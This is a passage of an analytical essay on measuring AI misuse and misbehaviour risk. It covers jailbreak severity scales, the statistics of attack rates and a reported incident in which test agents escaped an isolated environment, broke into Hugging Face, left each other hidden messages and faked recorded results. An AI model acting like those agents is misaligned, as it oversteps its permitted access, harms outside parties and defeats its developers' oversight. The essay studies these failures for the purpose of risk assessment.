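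A rating also needs a date, because both effects can change the rating even if the jailbreak and the model stay the same. The Log4Shell examples already treat capability gain this way. Raters could do the same for discoverability by repeating the search whenever a better attacking model becomes available.

### Objections to the draft

Most of the published criticism concerns missing context and who does the rating. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft with CVSS, the scoring system for software flaws, and calls the four criteria a solid foundation. It argues for a common scale because jailbreaks will never disappear entirely, and cites a proof by the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. Such a proof does not show how long it takes to find a prompt that works, which is why discoverability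 matters.

Resilient Cyber's main complaint is that a severity score on its own leaves out where the model is running. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is far less dangerous than the same jailbreak of an agent that can change a company's live systems. The newsletter also argues that companies will lack credibility if they own the scale used to judge their own models. It would prefer an independent organisation such as OWASP, a software-security non-profit, which is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. (The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project.)

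Outside researchers have already run into the problem of companies judging themselves. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave and others report that AI companies listen to FAR.AI, the testing organisation Gleave leads, but dispute how severe its findings are and decide alone when to update their safeguards. A common scale would at least show which score the two sides disagree about. An outsider could settle a disagreement about discoverability by giving a public model a fixed budget and seeing whether it finds the jailbreak.

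Other raters leave the difficulty of the search out altogether. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug bounty programme for AI models, calculates a score out of ten:

10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

V is the share of AI companies affected, M the share of models, R the share of harmful subjects the technique can be adapted to, and F the average fidelity of the output. A jailbreak that affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, adapts to two of three subjects and has 80 per cent fidelity scores about 6.95. The score would be the same whether a specialist needed four months to find the jailbreak or a model needed a day. Raters therefore can't underestimate a jailbreak by assuming that only experts will find it, but they also can't credit a developer for making it harder to find.

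0DIN's formula also gives a higher score to a technique that works on many companies' models, so the score reflects how widespread a weakness is. Anthropic's scale lowers the rating when the same help is available elsewhere, because it is meant to reflect how much one company's failure adds to what attackers can already do.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system, as Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The system's criteria include capability gain, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy. If raters judge ease of deployment by what a person can do unaided, they will underestimate attackers who can use a capable model.

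## Do past attack rates predict future attacks?

A severity rating covers one jailbreak that somebody has already found. A developer deciding whether a product is safe enough to release also has to estimate how many attacks to expect. The obvious starting point is the number of past attacks.

The record so far looks reassuring. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations* (2025) found that real attempts to jailbreak chatbots were not significantly more complex than ordinary conversations, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking, and did not become more complex over time. The paper concludes that the contest between attackers and defenders is "bounded by human ingenuity". *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) points out that the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year in which scammers could use ChatGPT.

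A forecast based on such a record needs three premises. The record has to include the attacks that took place, the conditions behind it have to last, and attackers must not change their plans in response to defences. The conclusion about human ingenuity already has trouble with changing conditions, since models can now search for jailbreaks too. (Attempts may also have stayed simple because simple attempts worked.)

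### Attacks missing from the record

Software security has some of the best records of past attacks. Most publicly disclosed software flaws have a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. The security company VulnCheck keeps a list of "known exploited vulnerabilities", the flaws that attackers have used. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reports 884 additions to the list in 2025.

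A flaw joins the list of exploited flaws only if someone notices an attack and reports it. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) quotes VulnCheck's finding that 118 sources were the first to report an exploited flaw in 2025. CrowdSec's own network, which VulnCheck had only just added, was among the sources that grew most. Some of the increase in recorded attacks may therefore come from more people watching.

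The list also counts flaws rather than attacks, so a flaw that attackers use once counts as much as one they use against 100,000 companies. Allodi (USENIX, 2018) reports that a handful of flaws carry several orders of magnitude more risk than most. He adds that field data generally describe untargeted attacks, in which someone tries a fixed set of exploits on internet users at large. Such data reveal little about patient attackers who pick one target, and those attackers may be the greatest threat to a developer.

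Jailbreaks are harder to count because the evidence is in private conversations, and the successful ones are often the hardest to notice. If attackers failed 1,000 times and succeeded 100 times, a developer whose monitoring catches nine in ten failures but only one in ten successes would record 900 failures and 10 successes. The success rate would appear to be 1.1 per cent when it is 9.1 per cent.

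### What 100,000 failures can show

In a controlled test the developer can count every try, but the number of tries limits what it can conclude. If each try has an independent chance p of success, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which such a run of failures would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

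The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. The table shows what the bound still allows if the public then makes a million tries a day.

| Tries without a success | Upper bound on p | Successes a day the test can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 0.3 |

The middle row has about as many tries as Anthropic's public bounty, which produced no universal jailbreak. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but 100,000 failures aren't enough to show that. The developer would need about 1.1 billion failures in a row to be 95 per cent confident that a million tries a day would produce less than one expected success a year.

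Even these bounds are too optimistic if the attempts resemble each other. If red-teamers make 100,000 attempts by trying 100 small variations of each of 1,000 approaches, and the variations make no difference, they have tested only 1,000 things. The bound is then 0.3 per cent of approaches.

### Attackers who learn from failure

The calculation fails if attackers use each failure to choose the next try. A combination lock with six ten-digit dials has a million combinations, so someone who makes 100,000 random guesses has about a 90% chance of never opening it. If every guess fails, the 3/n bound puts the chance of success per guess at no more than 3 in 100,000, which is correct because the true chance is one in a million. But if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, an attacker who listens can solve the dials one at a time and open the lock in at most 60 tries. That is a success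 rate of at least one in 60, more than 500 times the bound.

Refusals, partial answers and blocked messages can all help an attacker adjust its next attempt. That may be why attackers that adapted to the target's answers did so much better in Franco's tests than those that used fixed disguises.

A developer can get a more realistic bound on the chance of a successful attack by counting each complete search as one observation. After 20 failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds could still be as high as 14 per cent, and that bound holds only if the next attacker is no better than the ones tested. Complete searches by a strong attacker are expensive, so few developers will have hundreds of them.

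### Attackers who choose their target

In the 2000s, several methods for deciding which US infrastructure to protect from terrorists multiplied threat (the chance of an attack), vulnerability (the chance that it succeeds) and consequence (the damage it does). This product has much the same form as N × p × q × H. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) objects that the formula ignores correlations between its factors. He also warns that estimates can go wrong if analysts assign probabilities directly to intelligent opponents' actions instead of modelling how those opponents pursue their goals.

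When attackers pick the easiest target, how often they attack any one target depends on how hard the others are to attack. In FAR.AI's tests, a random search for a universal jailbreak cost $58 on average for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If 1,000 attackers would be equally happy with either model, they all choose Grok, and Google has no attacks on record only because Grok was cheaper to jailbreak. If Grok's developer then raises the cost to $300, all 1,000 move to Gemini, even though Google has changed nothing.

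Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show how an attacker's research can make a forecast wrong. In their example, plan A has a 30 per cent chance of success and plan B has a 60 per cent chance, and a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can concentrate on one plan, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or split the budget, which cuts the toll of either plan to 200,000. Experts who expect the attacker to choose the plan more likely to succeed will concentrate on B.

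But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. The attacker then has a 40 per cent chance of learning that B would fail and switching to A. Splitting the budget now saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for concentrating on B. An AI model that can rehearse an attack, as GPT-Red did on a simulated vending machine, lets more attackers find out in advance whether an attack would work.

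Brown and Cox also give invented data in which past success rates point the wrong way.

| Attackers | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 succeeded (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Both groups together | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

A defender who sees only the bottom row will protect against A, even though B is easier for both groups. B looks hard only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the attempts at it. If a model gave those attackers elite skill, about 919 of the 1,011 attempts at B would succeed instead of 110. A safeguard's record has the same weakness if most of its attackers have been amateurs.

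Publishing an estimate can change attackers' behaviour too. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who avoids the attacks the defender ranks as most likely, because the defender will be ready for them, and the least likely ones, because they may not work. The attacker instead chooses from the middle of the list, which makes the ranking wrong. AI developers publish detailed accounts of which attacks they have tested, so people attacking their models could do the same.

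Ezell and colleagues, whom Brown and Cox were answering, did not accept this critique. They rightly held that all probabilities depend on what we currently know, for terrorism as much as for natural disasters. A defender does have to make some estimate, but past frequency is a better guide to storms than to terrorist attacks, because terrorists can read the estimate and investigate the defences.

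A committee of the US National Research Council came to a similar view in 2008, when it reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's assessment of 28 biological agents. The department had asked experts to estimate the probabilities of terrorists' decisions. The committee objected that these estimates reflected past events, while terrorists look ahead for weaknesses. It wanted the analysis to calculate the probability of each decision instead of taking it as an input, and advised against using the assessment for decisions until the department had corrected the assessment's faults.

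*Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, the final chapter of the National Academies' review, outlines alternatives. In one, the defender invests first, the attacker sees the investments and picks the most damaging attack still available, and the defender then limits the damage. The defender chooses the investments that make this worst case least damaging. Such a model needs information about what attackers can do, which red-teaming can provide, but not a past attack rate.

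### Attackers who wait for a better model

Attackers can also choose when to attack. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay with a simple mathematical model, considers an attacker who can use a strong jailbreak now or save it for a more capable AI model. Waiting is risky because the developer may fix the weakness, but a jailbreak that survives will unlock a more useful model.

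The model assumes that the chance of survival halves every h months, and that the value of a working jailbreak grows by its original amount each time capabilities double, which takes τ months. The expected value of waiting Δ months, compared with using the jailbreak now, is then

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay, h/ln 2 − τ, or no delay if this is negative. The essay uses 4.3 months for τ, based on how quickly the length of tasks models can complete has been doubling. With that value, an attacker should wait whenever the half-life h exceeds about three months.

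| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Expected value compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | None | The same |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 1.9 times |
| 24 months | 30 months | 3.4 times |

A year with few attacks could therefore mean that attackers have no effective jailbreak, or that they have one and are saving it for later. Faster progress in AI makes waiting more attractive, so the attack rate could be most misleading when capabilities are growing fastest. According to the essay, some skilled attackers may also not have started looking for jailbreaks because today's models are too weak for their purposes.

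According to the essay, it is reasonably likely that well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but it gives no direct evidence that they are. The stockpiling model also depends on attackers planning ahead and on developers strengthening their safeguards after an attack. If a developer doesn't fix known jailbreaks, attackers lose nothing by using theirs now.

AI attackers could end such a quiet period suddenly. If many people's models start to find the same jailbreaks, developers will hear of them sooner, and the half-life might fall from a year to a month. The best delay would then drop from 13 months to zero, giving everyone with a saved jailbreak a reason to use it immediately.

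### Why most possible attacks never happen

The best argument for predicting future attacks from past rates is that the rates are low for reasons that may last. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) ask why most internet users come to no harm in a given year although many neglect security. They answer that someone who attacks people en masse has to profit on average across everyone attacked. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but learning the names of a million customers' dogs costs far more than those accounts are worth.

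Herley develops the argument in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*. A financially motivated attacker keeps attacking only if E(G) > C, where E(G) is the average gain per attack, including failures, and C is the average cost. The cost includes finding suitable victims and turning access into money, and both are hard. If one person in 10,000 is a profitable target and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off, they must find a visible trait that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. Even a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

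Herley distinguishes scalable attacks, such as mass phishing, from attacks that need work on each victim. Sending a phishing email to twice as many people takes almost no extra work, but researching twice as many victims takes twice as much. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that an attacker who researches each victim has to find people whose value is well above average. Most people are safe from that attacker because they aren't worth the effort.

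The phishing figures fit this account. Lukošiūtė and Swanda note that phishing fell suddenly in 2023, which the Anti-Phishing Working Group attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web domains. Writing the emails was probably not what limited scammers, so a model that writes them well changed little. Criminals also seem not to have needed adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an AI system. Researchers published thousands of papers on them in a decade, yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of malicious actors using the kind calculated from a model's gradients to cause harm in a working product.

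If the hard part of a crime comes after the jailbreak, easier jailbreaks may lead to few extra crimes. A developer can make this argument without assuming that attackers are stupid or that its record of past attacks is complete.

The weak point is that C can fall. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that security has long depended on a shortage of skilled labour, and that AI agents can do the work for each additional victim at almost no cost. Suppose a scammer spends $1 of labour to learn each person's dog's name, and one name in 10,000 opens an account worth $500. The average gain is five cents, so the scammer would lose 95 cents per person and has no reason to try. If a model finds each name for one cent, the scammer makes an average of four cents per person, or $40,000 per million people.

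In this example, the attack rate would stay at zero as the cost fell from $1 to five cents, but below five cents every person on the list would be worth attacking. Florêncio and Herley's argument therefore explains well why attacks are rare today, but it also implies that the rate may jump without first rising gradually. In practice, the jump would be smaller if banks reacted or if cashing out remained difficult.

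The argument also covers only people who want money. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible doesn't need the attack to pay for itself.

### What novices gained in the laboratory

A randomised trial gives the best support for the view that, for biological harm, the hard part comes later. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial mainly tested the factor q, which is what novices can do with the answers once those filters are out of the way.

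Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Growing cells was the only task with enough successes to compare heavier and lighter users of the models, and the heavier users did no better. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

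These results make it unlikely that those models provide a very large benefit. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95 per cent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). If q rises by no more than that, most of any large increase in expected harm must come from N, p or H.

A modest benefit is still quite possible. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, which suggests that the models helped people get further even though few finished.

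Hong and colleagues caution against using the trial as a worst-case estimate. It ran from June to August 2025, and the best models are now far more capable than the ones available that summer. Participants had only four hours of training with the models. The trial is good evidence about novices using mid-2025 models, but a developer that releases a much stronger model in 2027 would need a new trial.

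### Have the rates moved in 2026?

The number of software flaws that attackers exploit has risen, though not explosively. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counts 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of the year. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports a 10 per cent increase over the previous six months. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, found a steeper rise between 2024 and 2025, from 71 to 146 newly disclosed severe flaws with confirmed attacks.

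The share of published flaws that are exploited fell from 2.7 per cent in the second half of 2023 to 1.4 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck. This supports the view that most possible attacks never happen, but it does not show that attackers are doing less, because the number of reported flaws has grown. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* cites a 263 per cent increase in CVE submissions between 2020 and 2025, and *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that monthly disclosures doubled in 2026.

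Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, shows 57,883 published flaws and 674 new listings of exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026. It doesn't divide the second count by the first, because part of the growth in published flaws comes from allowing more organisations to issue CVE numbers. Counting exploit programs instead would overstate exploitation rather than understate it. VulnCheck found that much of the growth in published exploit code in 2025 was associated with AI-generated code, some of which didn't work.

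Attackers move quickly once a flaw is public, but the evidence is mixed on whether they are getting faster. CrowdSec tracked 332 exploited flaws from late 2024 to mid-2026 and saw attacks on 63 per cent of them within a week of publication, including 36 per cent within a day. Rapid7's report on the third quarter of 2026 gives a higher one-week figure of 71 per cent, cited in Pogorelec's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026). The two companies watch different systems, so the higher figure may not mean that attacks are speeding up. However, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

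Attackers have so far exploited few of the flaws that AI is known to have found. VulnCheck found evidence of real attacks on 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3 per cent, about the same share as for flaws in general. The low rate is probably not because the flaws are useless to attackers, since Markovic reports that half of the AI-discovered flaws allow remote code execution, which lets attackers run their own programs on somebody else's machine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* quotes VulnCheck's Garrity, who thinks the evidence for now favours defenders.

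However, the 1,061 flaws were all disclosed and credited to AI, and an attacker whose model finds a flaw has no reason to do either. Such a flaw would appear in the records, if at all, as one that attackers exploited before its CVE was published. A better test is therefore VulnCheck's figure for the share of exploited flaws that were exploited on or before the day of publication. That share rose from 23.6 per cent in 2024 to 29.0 per cent in 2025. It then fell to 23.4 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to ThreatCluster's *Hackers Exploit Vulnerabilities Before CVE Publication in 2026*.

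That is about 116 flaws in six months, compared with an average of 128 per half-year in 2025. If attackers' models were already finding many flaws before defenders did, the number would probably have risen. But the count stops at the end of June 2026, three weeks after Anthropic first released Fable 5 and more than two months before OpenAI's announcement about Astra.

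## What if the model acts without any human attacker?

Records of exploited flaws and phishing describe attacks that somebody chose to make. They say nothing about how often an AI agent will break into a system as a way to finish an ordinary job, so the developer needs a different calculation:

events per day = T × d × s

T is the number of tasks the model runs in a day. The model's disposition to misbehave, d, is the share of those tasks in which it tries a route that its instructions or restrictions forbid. Its ability, s, is the share of those tries that succeed. In the earlier formula, N × p × q × H, T replaces N and d × s replaces p.

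Suppose a model tries a forbidden route in one of every ten million tasks and always succeeds. At 100 million tasks a day, it would succeed ten times a day, or 3,650 times a year. A customer who gives the model 1,000 tasks a day would wait 27 years on average to see this happen, so almost every customer could truthfully report that the model has never misbehaved for them.

### Copies that fail together

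The ten events a day may come in clusters. All copies of a model have the same dispositions, so if one copy reacts badly to a broken tool, others that meet the same broken tool probably will too. Unlike people, whose attempts become linked when they share an exploit, the copies don't need to communicate for this to happen.

Suppose the model misbehaves only in a situation that arises on one day in 1,000, and on that day 10,000 copies misbehave. The average is ten failures a day, but a developer who watches for 100 days has a 90 per cent chance of seeing none. If failures were independent and averaged ten a day, the chance of a single day without one would be about 1 in 22,000. A quiet period is therefore much weaker evidence of a low failure rate when failures can cluster.

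### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company didn't know which model the attacker had used and suggests it was either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted downloadable one. Both guesses assume a human attacker. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

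OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must break into a program through a specified flaw. OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated". The agents had no direct internet access and could install software packages only through an internal service. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), the company had tested and validated this set-up.

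The agents found a previously unknown flaw in the package service and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them pass the test. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran programs on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

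OpenAI wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it had reduced their refusals and tested them without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in its products. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning covered most of OpenAI's internal coding agents, but not these tests.

Agents had begun leaving each other messages in the package service in May, and an internal team noticed some of the messages, along with forbidden internet access, later that month. On 27 June staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop it. That advice accepted the risk, but it probably wasn't the informed decision that SNIA's definition of risk acceptance requires. When the service failed a week later, the leaders who handled the outage didn't know how significant the agents' messages were. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were back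 on the internet the next day.

In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Brockman writes that the company had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models. OpenAI's technical report adds that the old controls reflected how the company understood the threat at the time.

The company then paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation and wider monitoring. The monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and testing in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools, and it adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed for that work. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also training models to stop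 or ask for clarification when a task is impossible.

### How far the failures clustered

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which should have worked alone. About 1,200 of them used a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of the research model.

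If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 3.5 per cent took part in the attack. But of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90 per cent joined in.

The 533 were not a random sample, since agents usually found the board while looking for ways to cheat on a task they couldn't solve. But participation also climbed quickly from about 20 per cent once one agent confirmed a way into Hugging Face's data. Whether a copy takes part can therefore depend on what other copies have just done, and a test that runs each copy alone would miss this.

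### A weakness that only a skilled outsider could use

OpenAI didn't know about the flaw in its package service, but it had accepted the risk that the service contained some flaw nobody had found, as every company that runs complex software does. This is usually reasonable, because an outsider who wanted to exploit such a flaw would have to get into the company's network, be skilled enough to find it, and have a reason to try.

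The agents were already inside, had the skill, and tried because they had a test to finish. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A developer that has accepted a weakness because only a skilled outsider could use it therefore has to check whether a model can reach that weakness during its work. If a model can, the scarcity of skilled outsiders no longer justifies leaving the weakness in place.

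The agents also exploited weaknesses that didn't require rare skill, such as login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the operator used familiar techniques with new speed and autonomy.

The economic argument of Florêncio and Herley, that most attacks never happen because they don't pay, gives little reassurance here either. The agents were spending OpenAI's computing budget, so they didn't have to cover the cost of an attack as a criminal would. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed more interested in how the automatic scorer worked than in the test's solutions, which OpenAI had first said they were after. Agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct answers within hours, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained in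 the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack did nothing to improve their scores.

This case does not show that the same models would have attacked anyone when running inside OpenAI's products. In OpenAI's later preliminary experiments with ExploitGym tasks, a model tried to compromise infrastructure less than a hundredth as often when it ran with the instructions and software that those products use.

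### One failure or 700?

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from this incident. If each of the 700 agents counts separately, up to 3.5 per cent of the runs failed. If the attack counts as one event, there was one failure among an unknown number of test series. Even if the number of series were known, one event would be compatible with an expected number anywhere between about 0.03 and 5.6, which is a 220-fold range. (This is the usual 95 per cent interval for a count of independent events.)

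OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that needed impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents to coincide. The models in the test were also told to hack something, which few customers ask for. But parts of the pattern had appeared in ordinary work. In May, an agent with a spreadsheet to complete couldn't open the linked files, so it tried, unsuccessfully, to get round the block on internet access. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the July attack was part of a broader pattern, because their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover that question.

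Counting published incidents doesn't solve the problem. In late July, OpenAI said it had found nothing else as severe. In September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident the company had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported further cases that month. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported another four in October, including two that OpenAI rated critical but had not discovered or disclosed for months.

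As with exploited software flaws, the list may have grown partly because people looked harder. Even a complete list would not give a rate without the number of tasks the models had run. Epoch AI, a research group, expects many more attacks of this sophistication if such capabilities become widely available or AI systems take offensive action on their own, but its forecast doesn't include an estimate of how often models will take such action.

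### Accepting a risk because the model behaves well

A developer can reply that it doesn't need a record of incidents, because it can measure d directly. That is a legitimate reason to accept a risk. Companies already accept that some of their engineers could wreck their systems, because they have reason to trust those engineers. A developer can also test its model far more thoroughly than anyone could test potential criminals, by giving ten million test tasks to copies identical to the ones it will use.

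It is hard to gather enough evidence that misbehaviour is rare. As with failed jailbreaks, n tests without misbehaviour give a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3/n on its rate. The table applies this bound to a model that runs 100 million tasks a day, assuming every attempt succeeds.

| Events the developer would accept | Highest acceptable d | Tests without misbehaviour needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten a day | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
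| One a day | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
| One a year | 1 in 36.5 billion | about 110 billion |

Real use would supply 110 billion tasks in three years, but only if the monitors missed nothing and the developer didn't replace the model.

A developer needs far fewer tests if it knows in which situations a model misbehaves. In the ExploitGym tests, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its task is impossible, and one task in 10,000 is impossible. To show that the overall rate is below one in ten million, the developer has to show that the model misbehaves in fewer than one in 1,000 impossible tasks. That takes about 3,000 tests instead of 30 million.

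This shortcut fails if the developer overlooks a dangerous situation. OpenAI's agents were more likely to join the message board when they had harder tasks and did more reasoning. A good test would include both, along with exposed credentials and messages from other agents. OpenAI learned how much these conditions mattered by investigating the attack.

The tests also have to measure what the model does, because its opinions may not reliably predict its actions. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, or questioned whether it was ethical, and then usually carried on with it. The same model could have done very well on a questionnaire about acceptable behaviour.

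A low disposition to misbehave in one set-up can't justify running the model in another. OpenAI's hundredfold improvement is encouraging, but it depends on the instructions and software that were missing in July. The improvement is also relative, so if the model misbehaved in 3 per cent of such tasks without those instructions and software, it would still misbehave in 300 out of every million with them.

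Training can also change the model's tendencies. OpenAI's review found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the environment became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. The developer therefore has to repeat the measurement as training continues. OpenAI now requires "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" throughout training, although its announcement doesn't specify an acceptable rate.

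All of this assumes the developer can recognise misbehaviour when it happens. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those they studied, in which agents had faked some of the recorded results of their actions. The fakes they noticed were small experiments. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately use, which is hard to reconcile with that finding. The estimate of d would also be too low if the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

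OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company made this assessment after it knew what had happened, so the assessment is weaker evidence about how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour.

### When the model is as good as the red team

A developer who can't show that d is low enough may argue that s is close to zero, because human experts tried to break out of the same environment and failed. This is a good argument while the model is clearly weaker than the experts. If the model is as good as they are, their failure shows only that a limited number of attempts at that skill level didn't succeed, and the model may make many more.

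A small team can easily miss what many more searchers would find, as in the example of 20 red-teamers and 10,000 users. Copies of a model may repeat each other's work and so find less than the same number of independent searchers. But the agents in July pooled their discoveries, and Wijk and colleagues believe this let them reach milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

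Once a model is better than the experts, their failure doesn't give a rough bound on what one copy can do. As early as August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. A developer of such a model should assume that s is close to 1 for any single barrier, unless it has tested the barrier with an attacker at least as capable as the model. The developer then has to rely mostly on a low d, together with further barriers that don't all fail for the same reason.

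OpenAI likewise advises in its technical report against assuming that any one control is fully robust. The company is developing tools that use its own models to attack its research environments regularly. The attacker in such a test can be as capable as the model itself, but the developer also has to let it search extensively enough. The ExploitGym runs were in effect an unplanned test of this kind, with tens of thousands of agents, and they exposed flaws that OpenAI had missed when it validated the environment.

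## What do other fields assume when they cannot estimate the chance of attack?

Cryptographers, nuclear regulators and medical device makers have long had to plan for attacks whose frequency they couldn't estimate. They mostly leave the chance of an attack out of the calculation and make a pessimistic assumption instead. Other security standards still grade an attack by how much skill it takes, so a capable model can make their ratings wrong.

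### Ciphers that the enemy may study

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for an army's cipher. One is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. If many officers carry the code tables, the enemy may capture a set in any battle. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) states the modern version, that security must come only from the choice of key and the designer should treat everything else as public.

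Kerckhoffs also answered an argument much like that of the developer whose safeguards took a specialist four months to break. Experts of his day held that an army's cipher only had to resist attack for three or four hours, because wartime orders mattered for no longer than that.

Kerckhoffs thought this was plausible but wrong. Some messages stay sensitive for longer, such as those from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. Once the enemy has broken one message, they can also instantly read every later message that uses the same key. His opponents replied that the army could change its keys, but he doubted it could do so reliably during a long campaign.

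A universal jailbreak is like a broken key, because once one person has spent hours finding it, everyone else can use it without repeating the work. Repairing the safeguard is like changing the key, and Kerckhoffs's doubt applies to both. He also blamed the confidence in weak ciphers partly on a lack of serious work on codebreaking. Military instructors were recommending systems that a moderately experienced codebreaker could solve in under an hour.

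In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Claude Shannon assumes that the enemy knows the cipher system. He calls this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because the enemy will eventually find the system out. He measures a cipher's practical secrecy by W(N), the average work needed to find the key from N intercepted letters. The designer has to keep W(N) high enough that the enemy gives up or finds the key too late.

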